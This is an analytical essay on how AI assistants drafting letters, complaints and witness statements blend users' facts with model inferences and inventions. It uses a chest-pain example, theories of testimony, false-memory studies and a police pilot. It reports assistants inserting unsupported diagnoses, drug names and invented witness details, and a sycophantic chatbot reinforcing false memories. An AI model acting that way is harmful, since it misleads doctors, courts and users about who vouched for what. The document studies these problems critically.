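# Telling a User's Facts from a Model's Inferences in Documents Drafted by AI Assistants

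## From a person's own account to a document for an expert

Writing is one of the main things people use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for. Often the writing is for a professional, such as a message to a doctor, a complaint to a regulator, a statement for a court or a report to the police. The user types a rough description of what happened and asks for something clear and presentable. The assistant returns finished prose in the first person, which can include details the user never gave, written in the same confident voice as the details the user did give.

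The *account* is what the user tells the assistant, in the user's own words, before any drafting. The assistant uses it to write the *draft* for an *expert reader*, the professional who must judge or act on the draft and who usually sees only that document. A *user-supplied fact* is a claim in the draft that is also in the account, whether or not it is true. A *model inference* is a claim in the draft that is missing from the account but that the model derived from it, usually with the help of general knowledge. An *invention* is a claim in the draft that has no support in the account. *Separability* is how well a reader of the draft can tell user-supplied facts from inferences and inventions.

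An expert weighs a claim by its source because different people are in a position to know different things. A patient knows better than anyone what their chest feels like and when, but is a poor source on the state of their arteries, which nobody can feel. So a doctor treats "tight on the stairs" as evidence and "angina" as a conclusion drawn from evidence, and wants to know who drew it. A cardiologist's diagnosis after an exercise test counts for a lot, while a program's guess based on three sentences adds little to the sentences themselves.

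Probability theory makes that last point exact. Let H stand for heart disease, A for the account, and M for an inference that the model computes from A and textbook knowledge. For a doctor who has A and knows the textbooks, M adds nothing:

P(H | A, M) = P(H | A)

A doctor who gets M without A can be misled. A diagnosis written as the patient's own statement looks like a separate finding, perhaps from an earlier clinic visit, and a doctor who reads it that way raises P(H) because of a test that nobody ran. A good model may reason from A better than a hurried doctor would, and then M is useful advice, provided the doctor knows it is advice and can also see A.

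### The chest-pain example

The chest-pain example is invented. A user types this account and asks the assistant for a message to a doctor:

> I've had a tight feeling in my chest, maybe since spring, mostly on the stairs I think. Dad had something with his heart. I stopped the water tablets because they made me dizzy.

The assistant writes this draft:

> I have had exertional angina since March. My father had coronary artery disease. I discontinued furosemide because of orthostatic hypotension.

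Exertional angina is chest discomfort that comes on when the heart muscle needs more blood than it is getting, and that eases with rest. Tightness on the stairs fits that description, but asthma and anaemia can also cause it. Coronary artery disease is a narrowing of the arteries that feed the heart muscle, usually by fatty deposits. "Something with his heart" could also mean a leaking valve or an irregular rhythm. The difference matters to the doctor because coronary disease in a parent, especially one who developed it young, raises the patient's own risk.

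"Water tablets" is the everyday name for diuretics, drugs that make the kidneys pass more salt and water. Furosemide is one of several. Doctors prescribe it mainly for fluid that builds up in heart failure and in kidney or liver disease, and often choose a different diuretic for ordinary high blood pressure, so a reader who sees "furosemide" could infer a medical history that this user may not have. Orthostatic hypotension is a fall in blood pressure on standing up, usually defined as a drop of at least 20 millimetres of mercury in the upper reading, or at least 10 in the lower one, within three minutes. Identifying it requires blood pressure measurements, but the user only reported feeling dizzy.

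The draft makes seven claims:

| Claim in the draft | Nearest words in the account | Stated in the account? |
|---|---|---|
| The trouble comes on with exertion | "mostly on the stairs I think" | Yes |
| The user stopped taking a drug | "I stopped the water tablets" | Yes |
| The trouble is angina | "a tight feeling in my chest" | No |
| It began in March | "maybe since spring" | No |
| The father had coronary artery disease | "something with his heart" | No |
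| The drug was furosemide | "the water tablets" | No |
| The reason was orthostatic hypotension | "they made me dizzy" | No |

Two of the seven are user-supplied facts, though the draft dropped the user's "mostly" and "I think" from the one about exertion. The other five are model inferences. Each is based on a phrase in the account, but some are better guesses than others. Angina is a reasonable first thought, while March is only one of three spring months, and the user wasn't even sure of the season. If the draft had added that the pain spreads to the left arm, that would have been an invention.

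All five inferences may be correct, but the doctor cannot tell from the draft that nobody has made a diagnosis or measured blood pressure, or that the user never named the drug.

### How a language model drafts

The program inside an assistant is a large language model, which produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. In symbols, each step computes

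p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here x is the prompt, which contains the account and the user's request; y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the tokens of the draft so far; and θ is the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusted until the model predicted text well. θ contains what people loosely call the model's knowledge. Every probability depends on both x and θ. The program does not have separate steps for consulting the account and consulting general knowledge.

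After "I discontinued" in the draft, "furosemide" is a likely next word because the prompt contains "water tablets" and the model's parameters encode an association between the two terms, learned from a great deal of medical writing. The model outputs the word with no record of what made it likely. The draft could have been identical if the user had typed "furosemide" instead.

A model uses its parameters even when it only repeats what the user said, as the change from "stopped" to "discontinued" shows, so it may be impossible to say clearly whether a single word came from the user or the model. It is usually possible to say where a claim came from, because anyone who has the user's account can check whether the claim is in it, as in the table above. The expert reader has only the draft and can't reliably work out from it what the user said, because two different accounts can lead to the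 same draft.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, describe the same pattern for tone. A reader could learn to correct for polishing if it shifted the tone of every message by the same amount, but not if it turned differently hostile messages into nearly the same text. A classifier they retrained on polished messages recovered only 39% of the lost toxicity signal. That figure depends heavily on the model, and one that changed only a tenth of the tokens preserved nearly all the tone signals they measured. Although the figure does not apply to medical facts, an expert likewise cannot recover the differences between accounts that a model has turned into nearly the same text.

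### Who wrote the words and who supplied the facts

People who worry about AI-written documents often confuse who wrote the words with who supplied the facts, although the two can differ.

*The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) reports three online experiments in which 1,010 US participants played complaint handlers at a financial firm. They read complaints with matching factual content that differed in clarity, coherence and professional tone, and the versions that a language model had improved were more likely to win relief. The paper also analyses real complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), and estimates that using a model raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points. Handlers lose little when a model words such a complaint, because the facts still come from the customer.

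In the reverse case, the user writes the document but includes a model's inference, and the text doesn't show where it came from. Suppose the user in the chest-pain example asks an assistant what tightness on the stairs might mean, reads the words "exertional angina", and then writes to the doctor without the assistant's help: "I've had exertional angina since spring." The diagnosis came from the model, even though the user wrote the whole message. A quarter of US adults use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, according to a June 2026 survey in Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. The survey did not cover how many of them then repeat the answer to a doctor as their own statement.

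Some help falls between the two cases because it shapes what a person notices. In the diary study *More than Decision Support* (2026), 18 of 25 patients reported that language models had guided them to accurate, clear and professional descriptions of their symptoms. One patient's assistant suggested describing changes in the fluid from a wound and any sensations during movement. The patient made the observations, so they are still user-supplied facts even though the assistant chose the topics, and they are probably better than what the doctor would otherwise have had.

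A model asked only to correct a user's grammar may also change the user's claims. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 86 essays that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and in one condition asked only for grammar corrections. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". The corrected version dropped the "perhaps" and added that tensions would last until production costs came down, which was not in the student's passage. The prompt also included an expert's comments on each essay, which may have suggested the addition.

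### How common assisted writing is

Every published count of AI-assisted writing is based on wording, because software can detect a model's style in a finished text but cannot recover the account the user originally gave. The counts therefore indicate how common assisted writing is, but not what share of documents contain a model's inferences.

The newest figures for US federal courts come from Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*. They drew 200 civil complaints at random from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran a commercial detector over them. It found AI-generated text in 1.0% of complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026. With a sample of 200, sampling error alone means the latest share could be between roughly 13% and 24%. The sample includes complaints by lawyers and came from an archive filled largely by lawyers, journalists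 and researchers, so people without a lawyer are under-represented. If these people use AI more than lawyers do, the true share is higher.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that detection software is a suspect research method, and that the paper it answers neglects other reasons people sue without a lawyer, such as the economy. Those reasons may help explain why filings rose, but they do not affect the count of AI text. False alarms cannot account for the 18% share, because the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, when almost nobody had AI writing tools. Missed cases are harder to rule out, but they would make the true share higher.

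Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studied only people who sued without a lawyer, in civil rights cases and a category of cases under other federal statutes. His measure of AI-consistent drafting combines even sentence length, varied vocabulary and words that models overuse. After subtracting the share of complaints that already scored high before ChatGPT, he estimated that 13.9% of free-form complaints from the end of 2022 to 2025 were consistent with AI drafting, compared with 4.3% of those on court templates. These are averages over a period of fast growth, so the rates at its end were probably higher. The flagged free-form complaints also contained more legal citations, with a median of 6.0 per thousand words against 4.4 in the other free-form complaints. Few first-time plaintiffs know legal citations from memory, which suggests that the assistants were supplying content as well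 as wording, though a determined person can look up case law unaided.

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimated that roughly 18% of text in US financial complaints was AI-assisted by late 2024. This is still the figure writers quote most often for consumer complaints, and Chen and Chen cited it as late as November 2026. Shin and colleagues counted only near-certain cases and found AI assistance in 9.8% of complaints in March 2024. Updating these figures from the same source is now harder because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stopped publishing complaint narratives in August 2026, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives* (2026) reported. One reason the CFPB gave was that it cannot, as a practical matter, verify the allegations in them.

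Other complaint bodies offer impressions more than counts. The Russian daily Коммерсантъ (2026), citing The Guardian, reported that a senior caseworker in Britain's Labour Party estimated that half of the emails arriving there were AI-made in some way. In Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system*, a spokesperson for the country's financial complaints authority described AI-generated complaints that contain irrelevant, inaccurate or generic information. These are problems with the facts, of the kind a reader would notice if models were filling gaps in people's accounts. Brennan (2026), in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*, reports that Ireland's data protection commissioners have reacted by advising complainants to "submit something short and to the point", which comes close to asking for people's own accounts instead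 of AI drafts.

There seems to be no count of the patient messages that AI assistants draft. HealthDay's *Patient portals now routine part of health care* (2026) reports that, in a very large set of US health records, the number of portal messages per patient rose from 0.99 in 2020 to 2.50 in 2025. Pew Research Center found that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one health purpose, but its list of purposes did not include writing to a doctor. Patients do have a reason to want help with their messages. Staff who share an inbox often decide which messages reach the physician, and Medical Economics' *How patients write portal messages* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.6 million messages in which greeting, length and punctuation helped determine whether a patient's own physician replied.

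## What makes a statement testimony, and what signing a draft adds

A doctor who receives a message with a patient's name under it will normally assume that the patient vouches for every sentence. In the chest-pain example, the patient did send the message. Whether sending it makes "I have had exertional angina" the patient's own evidence depends on what people rely on when they take someone's word for something. Philosophers study this question under the topic of testimony.

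### What a hearer relies on

In philosophy, *testimony* covers everyday statements as well as evidence in court. A stranger's directions to a hotel count, and so does a friend's remark that the taco truck is open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives an influential definition by C. A. J. Coady, which has three conditions. First, the statement must be evidence for the claim, and the speaker must offer it as evidence. Second, the speaker must have the "competence, authority, or credentials" to state the claim truly. Third, the statement must bear on an open question and be directed to people who need evidence about it.

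Critics find this too strict, because a person who knows nothing about a subject can still testify about it, though badly. Jennifer Lackey instead defines testimony separately for speaker and hearer. A speaker testifies by reasonably intending to convey some information through what they say, and a statement is testimony for a hearer who reasonably takes it to convey that information. An AI draft can easily be testimony for its reader without the user having testified. The doctor reasonably reads "exertional angina" as information from the patient, but a patient who skimmed past the phrase never intended to convey a diagnosis.

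Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, distinguishes telling someone something from letting them overhear it. In his example, a woman who tells a man that it is noon invites him to trust her. He slights her if he ignores the invitation, which he would not do if he had overheard her telling someone else. If anyone challenges him about the time, he can also go back to her for a reason, and if she has none, she has "culpably misled" him. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, likewise holds that a speaker who tells someone something assumes responsibility for its truth, and that this gives the listener a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence.

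Critics of this view describe an eavesdropper who hears your friend tell you that the ice cream shop is open. Nobody has assured the eavesdropper of anything, yet she seems to have as good a reason as you do to believe it. If so, the friend's reliability justifies the belief, and the assurance adds nothing.

An expert reader, like the doctor, needs a source who is reliable and who can answer questions later. The patient is reliable about a symptom because the patient is the one who feels it. So for a document like the draft, a statement is testimony in the full sense when the speaker vouches for it, has access to what it describes, and can answer questions about it.

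Listeners also need to know how firmly a speaker vouches for a claim. Someone who speculates presents a claim as true without claiming to have good grounds for it, so the listener has to find the grounds elsewhere. Goldberg (2010), in *Assertion, Testimony and the Epistemic Significance of Speech*, concludes that a listener who is unsure whether a statement is a full assertion has a heavier burden than one who knows it is. A doctor who suspects that an assistant filled in parts of a patient's message has that burden with every line, including the patient's reliable report of having stopped a drug.

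### TsviBT's argument

The blogger TsviBT (2025), in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, applied these ideas to language models (LLMs). The essay drew a long discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety write. Its argument has four steps:

1. When people share words, they care about the thinking that produced the words, perhaps more than about the words themselves.
2. As of 2025, text from a language model does not have that kind of thinking behind it.
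3. So such text cannot do the job in communication that a person's own writing does.
4. So nobody should share it as if a person had written it, and readers are unwise to read it that way.

TsviBT argues that how a reader should interpret a text, and deal with the person who published it, depends on the process that produced it. This answers an objection to the first step, which is that readers only have the text, so two identical texts should have the same effect however they were produced. A doctor who got the same sentence about exertional angina from two patients would ask whether either had seen a cardiologist.

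TsviBT gives two further reasons to care about the source. Readers keep track of who turns out to be right about what, and they cannot do this if writers disown their mistakes as AI output. Readers also need to trace claims back to their origin. In one of the essay's examples, David thinks Alice should be ostracised because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got their opinions from Eve, David has one witness, not two as he thought. A doctor who reads "comes on with exertion" and "angina" as separate findings makes the same mistake, because the assistant inferred the second from the first.

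The second step drew the most resistance. TsviBT claimed that no mind is investigating anything behind a model's text, and commenters pointed to models that run code, look things up and correct themselves as they go. TsviBT answered that models lack the deeper thinking that generates new concepts. This dispute hardly matters for a letter to a doctor because, as another commenter put it, even if language models have minds, what they write is still not *your* testimony. LessWrong's moderators took the same view when they later rewrote their rules on AI text in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. They considered it enough that someone else produced the words, because a writer asked to defend a sentence may have to admit to not believing it. The argument still holds if its second step claims only that the thinking was not the signer's.

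The third step is too sweeping. One commenter compared two posts that might turn out to be a model's work. The first is an easily verified 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. The second is a collection of Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses. The number would keep all its value if a model had produced it, but the accounts would lose all of theirs, because readers can't check them without relying on the writer. Most of what a patient or a complainant reports is like the veterans' accounts. A doctor, for example, has no independent way to find out when a patient's chest first felt tight.

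Other commenters objected that the essay treats text as either a person's or a model's, when most use lies between dictation and full generation. TsviBT partly concedes this, writing that the more a person changes the model's text, "the less my objection applies, quantitatively". The LessWrong moderators allow light editing by a model but require a label on text that a model has substantially revised. One well-known contributor asked whether this applied to him, since he dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini model tidy it up in his style, and then edits the result. A moderator replied that transcription is a completely different case, and that such posts need no label if the later editing is light.

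For expert readers, though, the amount of editing is a poor measure, because the words and the facts can come from different sources. An assistant could leave 95% of a patient's dictated words unchanged and still mislead the doctor by adding one diagnosis. TsviBT asks why anyone who knows what they want to say wouldn't write it themselves. Shin and colleagues found better results for polished complaints, which is a good reason to use an assistant. A single draft can therefore contain both testimony and statements that aren't testimony, so each claim has to be judged separately.

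### What a signature adds

*Adoption* is the user's act of approving, signing or sending the draft as their own statement. It supplies the vouching that was missing when the assistant wrote the text, and gives the expert reader a person to question. Whether it also supplies access depends on what the user can check. The five inferences in the chest-pain example differ a good deal in this respect:

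| What the assistant added | What the user could check it against | What the user could then vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| The drug was furosemide | The label on the box | The name on the label |
| It began in March | Memory, a calendar, old messages | The month, if they really remember it |
| The father had coronary artery disease | A relative | What the relative said |
| The reason was orthostatic hypotension | A blood pressure reading from the time, if anyone took one | Otherwise, only the dizziness |
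| The trouble is angina | Nothing, without a medical assessment | Tightness in the chest on the stairs |

Suppose the user reads "since March" and remembers having to stop halfway up the stairs on the day a new sofa arrived, which was in March. The assistant guessed the month, but it is now the user's testimony, because the user has their own reason to believe it and can answer the doctor's questions about it. If the user only thinks March sounds about right, signing the draft turns "maybe since spring" into a firm date that the user doesn't remember.

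Even careful reading can't do the same for "angina". Signing makes the user responsible for a claim, and they may have to answer for it, but it doesn't put them in a position to know whether the claim is true. If the doctor asks who made the diagnosis, the user can only honestly answer that an assistant suggested it.

Patients often report diagnoses that they cannot verify, and doctors find these reports useful. Someone who writes "I have asthma" is usually passing on what a doctor told them, and a new doctor can look for the earlier doctor's notes. "Exertional angina" above a patient's signature misleads because it looks like the same kind of report.

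A more interesting defence of the signature draws on the debate over whether speakers can pass on knowledge they do not have. Many philosophers think they cannot. Lackey's counterexample is a creationist teacher who does not believe that humans evolved from *Homo erectus* but teaches it from the textbooks, and whose pupils seem to learn it. By the same reasoning, a patient might pass on a correct diagnosis without understanding it. However, the comparison depends on how good the speaker's source is. The textbooks draw on more than a century of research, while the assistant drew on three sentences that the doctor could have read directly. The comparison would be closer if the assistant had worked from the patient's test results, but even then the doctor would want to see them.

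### Solicitors, scribes and ghostwriters

People have long had others write for them. Scribes wrote letters for people who could not write, solicitors draft their clients' statements, and ghostwriters produce memoirs that famous people sign. One commenter on TsviBT's essay argued that nearly all of its complaints also apply to a human ghostwriter who expands a rough draft, and that nobody worried about ghostwriters because they cost so much more than a model.

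This objection shows that testimony need not be in words the witness chose, but it gives less support to counting facts the drafter added as testimony. A solicitor who needs the name of a drug will ordinarily ask the client, a ghostwriter interviews the subject at length, and a scribe mostly writes what he hears, so most of what they write comes from the person who signs. When any of them guesses to fill a gap, the result has the same defect as the assistant's "furosemide", and signing it does just as little to fix it.

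Courts are wary of human drafters too. According to the law firm Dechert, English rules in force since 2021 require those who prepare trial witness statements to avoid, as far as possible, anything that might alter a witness's recollection, and courts also expect the statements to be in the witness's own words. The comparison with solicitors therefore supports caution about AI assistants as much as tolerance.

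Assistants still differ from solicitors in two ways. A solicitor can lose their professional reputation and be called to account for a bad draft, while an assistant leaves the user to answer for it alone. The second difference favours the assistant, because a chat usually leaves a complete written record and a conversation in a solicitor's office often doesn't. An assistant can also ask for the name of the drug before it writes, so the technology doesn't force it to guess.

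### Why the user's own review can fail

All of this assumes that users notice what the assistant added, and they may not. The LessWrong moderators warn that a model's edits often change a writer's meaning in ways the writer would not endorse, and that readers tend to have trouble keeping their attention on the prose. The contributor who dictates his drafts proposed testing such text by whether the author stands by it as firmly as if he had written it himself. A moderator answered, "I basically don't trust people to correctly make this call," and another remark in the thread was that experienced users make the mistake too, though less often than new ones. These are impressions from people who read many submissions, and nobody there measured the error rate.

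Psychologists' leading theory of how such mistakes happen is the source monitoring framework. According to this theory, memories don't reliably include a record of their source, so people work out where a memory came from by using clues such as how much sensory detail it has, or whether they recall the effort of thinking it up. When the clues are weak, they fall back on how familiar or fluent the idea feels. The clues are weak for a model's prose because it is fluent, is about the user's own life, and sits in the same document as the user's words.

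Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested this with 184 people. Each participant came up with 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote a sentence about each one. For half the ideas and half the sentences they had to use text from a chatbot, and for the rest they worked alone. About a week later they saw the sentences again, mixed with 20 that they had never seen, and said where each idea and each sentence had come from. The researchers estimated how often people identified the source of an idea correctly:

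| Who had the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Source of the idea correct |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% |

People did worse than guessing in the third row, where they had put a chatbot's idea into their own words and usually remembered it as theirs. Someone who asks an assistant what tightness on the stairs might mean and then writes to the doctor unaided is in this situation. An inference in an assistant's draft is closer to the last row, where people claimed about a fifth of the chatbot's ideas as their own. They also overestimated the share of ideas they had identified correctly by 12 percentage points.

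The experiment is of limited use here because it tested ideas about public problems, and people may be better at recognising a false detail about their own chest. It also tested people after a week, whereas most users sign a draft within minutes, when they can still scroll up to see what they typed. The delay better matches what happens later, when a doctor or a barrister asks the user where a sentence in the draft came from.

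By then the memory of the event itself may have changed. People who encounter false information after an event tend to work it into what they remember, which psychologists call the *misinformation effect*. Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people a film of a car accident and found that their estimates of the cars' speed depended on the verb in the question, such as "hit" or "collided".

Loftus was also among the researchers who tried this with a language model. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery, two and a half minutes long. One group went straight to the memory test. The others first answered 25 questions, five of them misleading, in an online form, from a chatbot that followed a script, or from a chatbot that ran on a language model.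 One misleading question mentioned the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. The researchers instructed the language model to agree with whatever people answered and to reinforce it, so it praised those who accepted the car and added remarks about the vehicle. The table shows how many of the five false details people then remembered, on average:

| Group | Straight afterwards | One week later |
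|---|---|---|
| No questions before the test | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Online form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Language model | 1.82 | 1.84 |

People who had talked to the language model accepted 36% of the false details, compared with 11% in the first group, and were about twice as confident in them. The gap narrowed over the week, mostly because the first group's memories got worse. The scripted chatbot was not significantly more harmful than the form, but the language model was significantly more harmful than either. That suggests the harm came more from the language model's agreeable elaboration than from the chat format.

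An interviewer that asks leading questions and is instructed to agree is a harsher test than any normal drafting session, so 36% would be a bad estimate of drafting's effect on memory. But the assistant in the chest-pain example also elaborated on the user's account in an agreeable way. In *Should AI be helping police with their inquiries?*, May and Milne (2026) report that their own continuing research also found less accurate recall after people dealt with sycophantic AI, meaning systems that validate and build on what a person says instead of just receiving it. They have not yet given figures.

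The user who checked the month has no sure way to tell whether reading "March" brought back a memory of the sofa or helped create one. A user who wrote down what they remembered before seeing the draft could at least compare the two.

### R v FGD

This problem arose in an English rape trial that reached the Court of Appeal as *R v FGD* (2026). The complainant was the only prosecution witness. In cross-examination the defence challenged the complainant about where they had been at one point that night, and the next day the complainant brought screenshots to show their movements. The prosecution applied to recall the complainant so that the jury could see the screenshots, and the defence asked for a full download of the complainant's phone. The judge ordered the download, which turned up two documents containing a summary of what the complainant had recalled of the night, followed by 24 questions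 a defence lawyer might ask, with suggested answers. The complainant explained, "I had put stuff into AI to help me prepare myself for the court."

English law lets people prepare a witness for the experience of giving evidence, but forbids coaching on the content of that evidence. The Court of Appeal repeated the reasons from a 2005 case, *R v Momodou*. A dishonest witness will use coaching to improve their story, and an honest one may unconsciously shift the emphasis towards a version that seems more accurate or better remembered, even if the coach knows nothing about the events. Defence counsel argued that no cross-examination could now separate the complainant's own evidence from what had come from elsewhere. The trial judge agreed that a fair trial was impossible and halted the case.

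On 4 June 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed that decision and ordered a retrial. The complainant had given a recorded police interview years before using the AI, and had sent texts to friends at the time, so the assistant could not have influenced those earlier accounts. Only the answers in cross-examination were in doubt, and the jury could compare those with the ones the AI had suggested. The judges also noted that coaching normally happens in private, whereas here everything the AI had provided was on record and could be shown to the jury. They still warned that witnesses should be "firmly discouraged" from using AI to prepare their evidence, and that in an extreme case a court might have to consider excluding that evidence.

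The decision is weaker authority on coaching than it first appears, because the prosecution did not dispute on appeal that the documents amounted to coaching. Dechert still advises witnesses not to use AI to prepare written or oral evidence, and points out that the next case may have no early interview to rely on.

The judges in *R v FGD* had the AI's documents but did not know what the complainant had typed to get them, so they relied on the police interview and the texts for the complainant's own version. Someone who asks an assistant to draft a message to a doctor will rarely have given a recorded interview first. The nearest equivalent is the account they typed into the chat, which the doctor does not normally see.

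## What assistants change, add and leave out

Seven kinds of change cover nearly everything that a comparison of account and draft will turn up, and the chest-pain example contains four of them:

| Kind of change | What happens | In the chest-pain example |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | The draft repeats the account's own words | None |
| Compression | The draft restates something from the account in other words, usually fewer | The user stopped taking a drug; the trouble comes on with exertion |
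| Entailed inference | The draft adds a claim that must be true if the account is true | None, though "I used to take water tablets" would be one |
| Inference from outside knowledge | The draft fills in or explains something in the account with the help of knowledge from elsewhere | Angina, March, coronary artery disease, furosemide, orthostatic hypotension |
| Invention | The draft adds a claim that matches nothing in the account, or contradicts it | None, though pain in the left arm would be one |
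| Shift of attribution | The draft changes who seems to have observed, said or decided something | The user's own explanation, dizziness, becomes a finding that somebody must have measured |
| Omission | Something in the account has no counterpart in the draft | The tight feeling, the dizziness, the user's "maybe", "mostly" and "I think" |

A statement *entails* a claim if the claim is true in every situation in which the statement is true. Someone who has stopped taking water tablets must have taken them before, so the account entails "I used to take water tablets". That sentence is a model inference because the user never wrote it, but a reader of the account would already know it. Each of the five inferences in the draft could be false even if the whole account is true.

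Compression can change a claim too. "Exertional" covers running for a bus and carrying shopping, while the user mentioned only stairs.

A single phrase can also change the user's account in several ways. "Orthostatic hypotension" is an inference, makes the user's own explanation look like a measurement, and replaces the word "dizzy", which appears nowhere in the draft. The draft also replaces "a tight feeling in my chest" with "angina", so a doctor who doubts the angina can't go back to the symptom and reach a different diagnosis. They could if the draft had kept the user's words and added "possibly angina".

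The line between inference and invention is harder to draw. It is tempting to use probability, and to count a claim c as an inference if the account A makes it more likely than general knowledge K does alone:

P(c | A, K) > P(c | K)

But counting every claim that the account makes more likely is too broad. Tightness in the chest makes pain in the left arm more likely than it is in a random person, yet nobody would conclude from this account that the user's arm hurts. Requiring a claim to be more likely than not is too strict. It would rule out March, which has at best about a one-in-three chance of being right, although the model plainly got it from "spring". In Sydney, where spring starts in September, March would have no chance. A better test is whether the claim fills in or explains something the account mentions. The account mentions a start, a drug and a father's illness, but no arm.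 Probability is still useful for ranking the inferences, since a doctor would mind a one-in-three guess more than a nine-in-ten one.

### Diuretics, dates and technical words

Changing "water tablets" to "a diuretic" in a draft would be compression, because the terms mean the same thing, provided the user means by "water tablets" what other people mean. Sometimes the user doesn't. Someone who takes five different tablets may mix them up, and many blood pressure tablets that are not diuretics also cause dizziness.

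"Furosemide" goes further by naming a particular diuretic, which can cause a new misunderstanding. If the patient's record lists indapamide, another diuretic, the doctor could conclude that someone else has prescribed a second drug.

Dates raise a similar problem. When a user types "last Tuesday" on Saturday 5 December 2026, they could mean 1 December or, if they would call that "this Tuesday", 24 November. To replace the phrase with a date, the assistant has to know what day it is and choose between the two. If the user has made clear which Tuesday they mean and the assistant has the right date, the conversion is about as safe as an inference from outside knowledge can be. It goes wrong when the user pastes in older text, such as notes from a fortnight ago.

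In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran old consultations through AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the clinical note. One patient's pain had "started yesterday", but the note gave the start date as "August 9, 2026" because the software counted back from the day of the experiment. In another note, "last December" became December 2025, which contradicted the patient's stated age.

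A technical word can add a claim the user didn't make if its definition contains a condition that the everyday word lacks. Replacing "stopped" with "discontinued" adds no condition, but replacing "dizzy" with "hypotension" adds a blood pressure reading, and replacing "tight feeling" with "angina" adds a cause. If the user supplied the technical word, a draft that keeps it reports them correctly, even if they used it wrongly. Many people, for example, call any bad headache a "migraine".

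### Why a true inference is still a problem

People usually call it a *hallucination* when a language model produces a false or unsupported statement. Some use the word only for false statements, and on that usage "furosemide" stops being a hallucination as soon as the user finds the word on the box. It still isn't something the user told the assistant. Whether a claim is true and where it came from are separate questions, and a draft can get either one wrong:

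| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| The user said it | "I stopped the tablets", and they did | "It started in spring", but it was winter |
| The model added it | "Furosemide", and the box agrees | "Furosemide", but the box has indapamide on it |

A fact-checker who looked at the box would approve the true "furosemide" and reject the false one. An expert reader also needs to know whether the user stated the fact. Suppose 100 patients type the same account of tightness on the stairs, 20 of them have angina, and the assistant writes "I have had exertional angina" for all 100. If doctors have learned from experience that nine in ten patients who report an angina diagnosis have the condition, they will be about 90% sure of a diagnosis that is right 20% of the time. The 20 correct drafts contribute to this mistake as much as the 80 wrong ones, because the doctors are equally overconfident in each.

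The hallucination rate an audit finds depends heavily on whether it counts reasonable inferences as unsupported. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which Vachhani and colleagues, who work at a company that makes a scribe, checked the same clinical notes under two rules. They flagged 35.2% of the notes when they counted clinically reasonable inferences as unsupported, and 9.1% when they counted them as supported. So about three quarters of the notes flagged under the stricter rule were flagged only for reasonable inferences. The lenient rule makes some sense for a scribe, because the clinician who signs the note was in the room and could have drawn the same inference. It makes much less sense for a patient's message, because the reader was not there and has no transcript.

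### Invented details in police statements

Some of the clearest examples of an assistant inventing details come from a trial by Hertfordshire Constabulary, a police force just north of London. The force used Anathem Digital Assistant (ADA) on video interviews with people who had reported domestic abuse. ADA transcribed each interview, then turned the transcript into a first-person witness statement in two or three minutes. An officer corrected the statement and the witness signed it electronically.

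In *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement*, a study for the Open University, Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) examined the first version of ADA. They interviewed three officers who had used ADA, as well as senior officers, support staff and the developer. They also compared 14 ADA statements with 8 written by officers. The force had paused the project, so all the statements came from test transcripts or closed cases.

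ADA's users kept an error log, which includes details that ADA invented in witness statements. One statement described a woman as being of average height with brown hair, although nobody had described her. Another gave a man a stocky build and a history of violence. In a third, about two people outside an aunt's house, ADA added that the weather was clear and that nothing had blocked the witness's view. A fourth said a threat was made at about 18:00, two weeks earlier, although the witness had given no time.

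Police officers learn to ask eyewitnesses for these details because English courts judge an identification partly by how well the witness could see. A complete witness statement normally includes them, which is probably why the model added them when they were missing from the interview. A defence barrister is also likely to ask about them, and a witness who has signed "the weather was clear" without remembering the weather could look like a liar.

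Walley and Glasspoole-Bird report that inventions became rarer as the developer worked on the program, but they give no counts, and some of the early fixes caused new errors. They expected a few inventions to keep getting through. The officer who checks a statement relies on memory of the interview, often under time pressure, and may not notice one extra plausible detail. One officer was more confident because a misrepresentation would have to get past both the officer and the witness. But Zindulka and colleagues found that people often mistake a chatbot's ideas for their own, so both readers might miss an addition.

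The evaluation also prints three passages from an ADA statement beside an officer's versions from the same interview. In one, a man has swallowed tablets and the witness calls 999. The officer wrote that the man "knocked the phone out of my hand". In ADA's version, he took the phone from the witness's hand and disconnected the call, which sounds much more like a deliberate attempt to stop help from coming.

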